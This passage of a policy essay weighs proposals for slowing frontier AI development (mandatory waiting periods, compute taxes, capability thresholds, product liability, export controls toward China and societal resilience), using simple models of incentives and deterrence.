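The accord lets each signatory decide how much to spend, and a company that didn't sign can spend nothing. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a fraction of the one Amodei wants for everyone, which suggests how much difference a common rule would make. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including several of the most senior people who had been making its models more capable.

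In September, Amodei had considered another way to slow everybody down: limiting the computing power that labs use to make models more capable. A tax or a shortage of chips would have a similar effect on all the labs' work, including safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how developers divide their spending between performance and safety when computing power becomes more expensive. If the developers are alike, a higher price makes them safer if and only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

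Suppose performance grows with the 0.8 power of the computing used for it, and safety with the 0.4 power. If a tax raises the price of computing and every developer buys half as much for each, performance falls to 57% of its former level and safety to 76%. The models are then weaker, but safer relative to their performance. If the exponents are swapped, safety falls further than performance, and the tax makes things worse.

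Nobody knows which case applies to frontier AI. A safety idea may take the same resources whether it protects a small model or a large one, but OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing power of every run it covers, so the extra computing grows in proportion to use. Limiting only the research that makes models more capable would leave safety research unrestricted, but someone would have to tell the two apart, and much research serves both purposes.

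Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, but it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic could not tell from its own tests whether its models had become biologically dangerous, and an agency would face the same ambiguous results. A waiting period is cruder but much easier to enforce, because evaluators inside a lab can check a date more easily than they can judge intentions.

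### When a company meant well

Blocking a model can discourage deliberate shortcuts. Let t be the time a company saves by skipping a required safety step, q the chance that evaluators notice, and D the delay the government then imposes. Skipping the step doesn't pay, on average, when

qD > t.

If evaluators catch half of all violations and each one they catch leads to a four-month block, skipping a six-week step delays the company by about two months on average. Under the accord, skipping the step leads to no such delay unless the company imposes one on itself.

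The threat of punishment doesn't help when a company doesn't know it has made a mistake. It could not have deterred Anthropic from leaving its partner's test machines online, because Anthropic thought they were offline. In such a case, a rule helps by requiring that someone check beforehand and that other labs be told afterwards what went wrong. Heavy penalties could even discourage a company from looking for its honest mistakes. Aircraft accident investigators avoid assigning blame for much the same reason.

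Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability lawsuits, not a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. Sacks also thinks the fears are excessive, and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). An advantage of liability is that no official needs to know in advance what will go wrong. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December, cover software and let victims claim for a defective product without proving negligence.

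Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, he would make companies pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Cutter might have owed its victims nothing under that standard, because a jury found it liable without fault.

Neither kind of liability works well for a catastrophe, because no company can lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so that is the most it has a financial reason to spend on eliminating the risk. Owners who cared about the victims might spend more, but liability would not force them to.

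### Rivals abroad

No US law binds a Chinese developer directly. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each new generation of American models lost two to three months to the waiting period and Chinese companies lost none, a nine-month lead would disappear after three to five generations. This is the worst case, since work with older models could continue.

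Amodei thinks the lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while restricting its access to chips. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's reasoning and the three chip bills Amodei recommends, though he is less certain about the bills' details. Huang, whose company sells the chips, has opposed such restrictions all year.

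In the two-team race, export controls could help or fail, because the leader's safety level depends on its lead divided by its rival's enmity. If controls doubled both the lead and the rival's enmity, the leader would be no safer. Cooperation is a way to reduce the enmity instead. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, but such a pact, like the accord, would raise the question of what happens to a signatory that breaks it.

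### If the rules come late

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and are preparing AI legislation. Writing for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill will have to survive a veto from a president who wants to keep rules light. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. States can act sooner, and California and New York already have laws that Amodei would like to strengthen.

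Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that society should put much more effort into resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change a great deal, but think its effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations adapt. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

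A great advantage of resilience here is that it doesn't require the least careful developer to cooperate. A hospital that has repaired its software is protected against an attacker using any company's model, including a foreign one or one downloaded for free. But resilience moves the burden of safety from the developer to everyone else, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software are already struggling with the flaws that AI has found. It also offers little protection against a disaster that leaves no chance to recover. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. Readers who think superintelligence is a likely result have more reason to want limits on training as well.

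On the day Amodei published his outline, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. A law could have delayed the models that found the attack. If the attack ever becomes practical, protecting people's data will require replacing the encryption on every system that uses it.
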